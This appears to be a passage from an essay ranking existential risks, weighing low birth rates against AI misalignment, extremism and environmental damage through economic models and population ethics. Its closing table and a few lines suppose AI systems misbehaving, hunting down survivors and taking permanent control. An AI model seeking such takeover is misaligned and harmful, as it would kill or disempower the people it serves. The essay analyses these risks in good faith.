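The 300-year delay is hypothetical. If low birth rates had a one in ten chance of causing it, and the risk to survival were 0.1% a year, the expected fall in the chance of survival would be 2.6%. To match the 10% risk that Ord gives AI, the chance of the delay would have to be about 39%.

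The example also assumes that the danger eventually ends. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad doubts. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity could expect to last about another 1,000 years with or without stagnation, so there would be no safe period for stagnation to delay. Removing every danger for a century would add only 100 years to that figure. This applies to AI as much as to birth rates, so anyone who ranks either by its effect on the very long future needs a reason to think later centuries will be much safer than this one.

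Slower research may also postpone the dangers that come with new inventions, which would give people longer to prepare for them. But nuclear weapons already exist, so they threaten people in every extra year.

Suppose the arrival of superhuman AI carries a one-off 10% risk, and 300 more years of preparation would halve it. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, the delay lowers the chance of surviving both AI and those dangers from 90% to 70%. If they carry only 0.01% a year, the delay raises it from 90% to 92%. The delay makes no difference to the chance of survival when the other dangers carry a risk of about 0.018% a year, or 1.8% a century.

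Ord's estimates for every risk except AI add up to nearly 9% a century, which suggests that the delay would do more harm than good. However, most of that 9% comes from engineered pandemics and unforeseen inventions, and slower research would hold back some of those too. Stagnation probably increases the danger from existing weapons, but it is unclear whether it raises the total risk.

### Which threat comes first

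Low birth rates can prolong the danger only if nothing transforms the world first. In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, Scott Alexander argues that predictions about 2100 are pointless because it "is not a real year". He expects AI or genetic engineering for intelligence to have changed life beyond recognition by then, and puts the chance that neither does at 5–10%.

He argues in part that a threat due in 2300 matters only if humanity survives the threats of this century. By itself this makes only a modest difference. If AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity's prospects, every later threat becomes a tenth less important.

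It matters much more that people who survive this century may no longer depend on births for new ideas and labour. If the chance that they still do is only 5–10%, the 26% loss in the example shrinks to 1.3–2.6%, even if low births are certain to cause the 300-year delay in that case. Alexander may be too confident, but recent forecasts also put human-level AI before the population peak. He goes too far in calling the idea that underpopulation could cause extinction "100% false", because it is still remotely possible.

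A threat that arrives late may still need early attention. Geruso and Spears note that Wolfgang Lutz and other demographers have suggested societies can fall into a "low fertility trap", in which the economy, culture and people's wishes adapt to small families and make low birth rates hard to reverse. If the trap is real, some research now could achieve more than a large programme in 2200. That is a reason to start work on birth rates early, but not to put them ahead of a danger that could arrive within 20 years.

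### If most people die but some survive

Many rankings treat extinction as far worse than other catastrophes because of an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He argued that the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) quantifies this by supposing that humanity could last another billion years and that the population would recover to 10 billion within a thousand years of the smaller war. Under these assumptions, the smaller war would lose just under 8,000 billion years of human life, and extinction would lose more than a million times as much.

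The comparison depends on that recovery. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) examined whether it would happen in three standard economic models of how people decide how many children to have.

| Model | What determines family size | If half of all people die and their property survives |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Customs about the ideal family | The population stays half as large as it would have been |
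| Malthusian | The supply of land and other natural resources | Survivors have more resources each, raise more children and restore the population |
| Barro-Becker | Parents' choice between children, work and spending | The population ends up less than half as large as it would have been |

In the Barro-Becker model, a shortage of workers raises wages, so people can afford more children, but each hour of childcare also costs them more in lost pay. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13%, while a larger loss leads to a permanent loss even greater than the initial one. They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers.

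They make a more general argument about wars that destroy property as well as lives. If a war kills half of all people and destroys half of all buildings and machines, each survivor has as much to work with as before. Wages and wealth per person do not change, so the survivors have no economic reason to have larger families, and the population stays at half its former size.

Alexandrie and Eden compare such disasters by dividing the share of all present and future lives lost by the share of present lives lost. Extinction scores 1 (100% ÷ 100%), and so does the war that destroys half of everything (50% ÷ 50%). A disaster from which the population fully recovers scores close to zero, because nearly all future lives still happen.

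This ratio measures the value of extra spending only if governments already divide their money so that the last dollar spent on each danger saves the same number of present lives. In that case, someone who cares about future people should put the next dollar where the ratio is highest. The ratio can be as high for a war as for extinction, so preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective.

That assumption about governments is the weak point. Governments spend little on preparing for pandemics, even though Covid showed how much one can harm people alive today. If some dangers get too little money even by that short-term standard, an extra dollar may do far more good there than the ratio suggests. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a later commentary on the paper, also objects that spending can't protect against only one size of disaster. Preparing for pandemics,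 for example, reduces the risk of mild, severe and extreme ones together.

In one calculation by Alexandrie and Eden, spending $100 adds about 275 billion future lives, roughly 1,000 times a published estimate for preventing pandemics that could cause extinction. The spending combines $5,000 for bed nets that save one person from malaria with $40,000 of investment to keep the amount of capital per person from falling. The calculation assumes that saving one person makes the population permanently larger by the same proportion, and that humanity can expect 10^24 future lives. They do not take the result literally, and nobody should, because it implies that each person saved today adds 125 trillion future lives. With fertility at 1.66, saving that person would add only about five lives in total, including their own and those of all their descendants.

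The paper does show that extinction shouldn't automatically rank first. It strengthens the case for preventing a nuclear war that most people would survive and, under the Malthusian model, for protecting farmland. If the supply of land limits how many people can live, permanently losing a tenth of it would permanently lower the population by a tenth. Alexandrie and Eden note that economists generally think this model no longer describes modern societies, though it could again if evolution or AI pushed growth back up against natural limits.

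### People who are never born

Depopulation ranks much higher for people who consider it a loss when someone is never born. If the population stayed at 10 billion and everyone lived for 100 years, 100 billion people would be born in the next thousand years. If fertility stays at 1.66, fewer than 30 billion more people will ever be born.

On the total view in ethics, every good life adds value whenever it is lived, so the missing 70 billion lives are a loss more than eight times the size of the present population. Thorstad notes that raising the birth rate could then matter more than preventing extinction. If low fertility means that only 20 to 30 billion more people would be born, a disaster that kills everyone would prevent fewer future lives than low fertility does.

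Other philosophers think it is good to improve people's lives but neutral, in itself, to create more happy people. On this view, having fewer children does no harm to those who are never born, so low birth rates matter only if they make life worse or more dangerous for people who do exist.

Killing people is bad on either view. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive amounts to more than 80 million expected deaths, not counting future people. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes, so governments do not need to accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading priority. AI misalignment therefore keeps much of its importance whichever view is right, while the importance of depopulation depends heavily on which view we accept.

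The total view also has to count bad lives. One critic of Chappell's post pointed out that twice as many people would mean twice as many with depression, and doubted that a larger population would solve such problems faster. Pettigrew argues that efforts to secure a long and happy future also slightly raise the chance of a long and miserable one. He concludes that if morality requires people to be risk-averse, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, they should hasten extinction instead of preventing it.

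Pettigrew expects many readers to find this conclusion troubling, and looks for ways to resist it. It follows only if people put great weight on a future that may be very unlikely. But even a milder aversion to the worst outcomes would move a permanent and cruel tyranny above a painless extinction, which would raise the rank of religious extremism and of AI in the hands of fanatics.

### What extra effort can change

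Spending on a large threat is a poor use of money if nobody can reduce it. Thorstad shows how much this can matter by reworking Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a $250 billion programme that cuts the existential risk from biology by 1%. On their most favourable assumptions, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved. If the total risk from all dangers is 20% a century, the cost rises to $50, because people saved from a pandemic may die in some other catastrophe. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250. The best health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

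A high total risk weakens the case for working on any single danger. The effect is much weaker if humanity can expect a safe period later, because each danger it avoids brings it closer to that period.

Low birth rates do badly by this standard so far, because there is no proven policy to fund. Nobody can reliably estimate how much a given sum would reduce the danger from misaligned AI either. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and their decisions can take effect within months.

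| Yardstick | Low birth rates | AI misalignment | Religious extremism | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction before 2100 | Almost no chance, because billions of people would still be alive | Highest of the four in most specialist estimates, partly because AI could hunt down survivors | Very unlikely, because few groups want everyone dead and fewer could do it | Very unlikely, because parts of the world would stay habitable |
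| Chance that it happens at all | High, because most people already live in countries at or below replacement fertility | Disputed, because systems have misbehaved but none has taken permanent control | Attacks will continue, but capturing an arsenal or the whole world is unlikely | Certain, because warming has begun |
| Effect on the very long future | Large only if the decline lasts for centuries and machines do not replace the missing people | Permanent if people can never regain control | Permanent only if a tyranny covers the world and nobody can remove it | Mostly indirect, because a damaged climate makes it harder to recover from other disasters |
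| Importance if people never born are not a loss | Much lower, because only the effects on living people count | Still high, because a takeover could kill or disempower everyone alive | Still serious, because extremists kill and oppress living people | Still serious, because heat and hunger kill living people |
| What extra effort can change | Little so far, because no policy has restored replacement fertility | Possibly a lot, because few companies are involved, but nobody has measured it | Beliefs are hard to change, but guarding weapons works whatever an attacker believes | A lot, because policy and cheaper clean power have already lowered projected warming |
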